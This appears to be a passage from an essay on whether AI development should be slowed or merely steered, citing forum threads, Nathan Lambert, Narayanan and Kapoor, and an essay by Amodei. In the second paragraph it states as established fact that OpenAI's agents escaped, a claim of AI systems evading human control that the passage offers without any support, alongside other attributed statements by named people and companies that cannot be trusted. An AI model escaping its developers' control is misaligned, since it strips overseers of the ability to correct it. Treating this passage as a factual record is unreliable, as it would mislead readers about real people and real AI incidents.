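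Supporters of steering can answer that speed is a crude thing to argue about. The Progress Forum thread *Do you think fast progress is dangerous?* opens with the observation that inventing the seat belt ten years earlier would have saved thousands of lives. A commenter agrees, but says that not every invention is like a seat belt, and that people should think about sequence instead of "slow" and "fast". The commenter wants safety tests to take as long as necessary but no longer, and concedes that this slows technology as clinical trials slow new drugs. This version of steering therefore still involves some delay, and the disagreement is about whether to delay everything or only the products that need testing.

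Steering AI without slowing it is also reasonable if slowing it is impossible, which is roughly what Amodei believed in 2025. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the escape of OpenAI's agents. These show that AI has become more dangerous, not that it has become easier to slow. His two positions don't strictly conflict, since it may be possible to slow AI even if it can't be stopped. But people who read him in 2025 could easily have concluded that the speed of AI wasn't worth trying to change.

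The opposite complaint is that arguments about speed crowd out better options. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the word "pacing" to "pause". Officials would struggle to enforce a limit on something they can't measure, but they could protect whistleblowers or repair government software without measuring it. Fights over restrictions can also make cooperation harder. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the debate over California's AI safety bill in 2024 helped unite people who were sceptical of catastrophic risks. Many of them thought the government was exceeding its authority, and they may now be suspicious of milder proposals too.

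The speed debate has helped at least one other measure, however. In his essay on slowing down, Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Alberto reports that Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who can check a company's safety practices would be useful at any pace of AI development. But if Trump's administration treats every proposal in the essay as part of a slowdown, it may refuse to require evaluators at companies that haven't volunteered.
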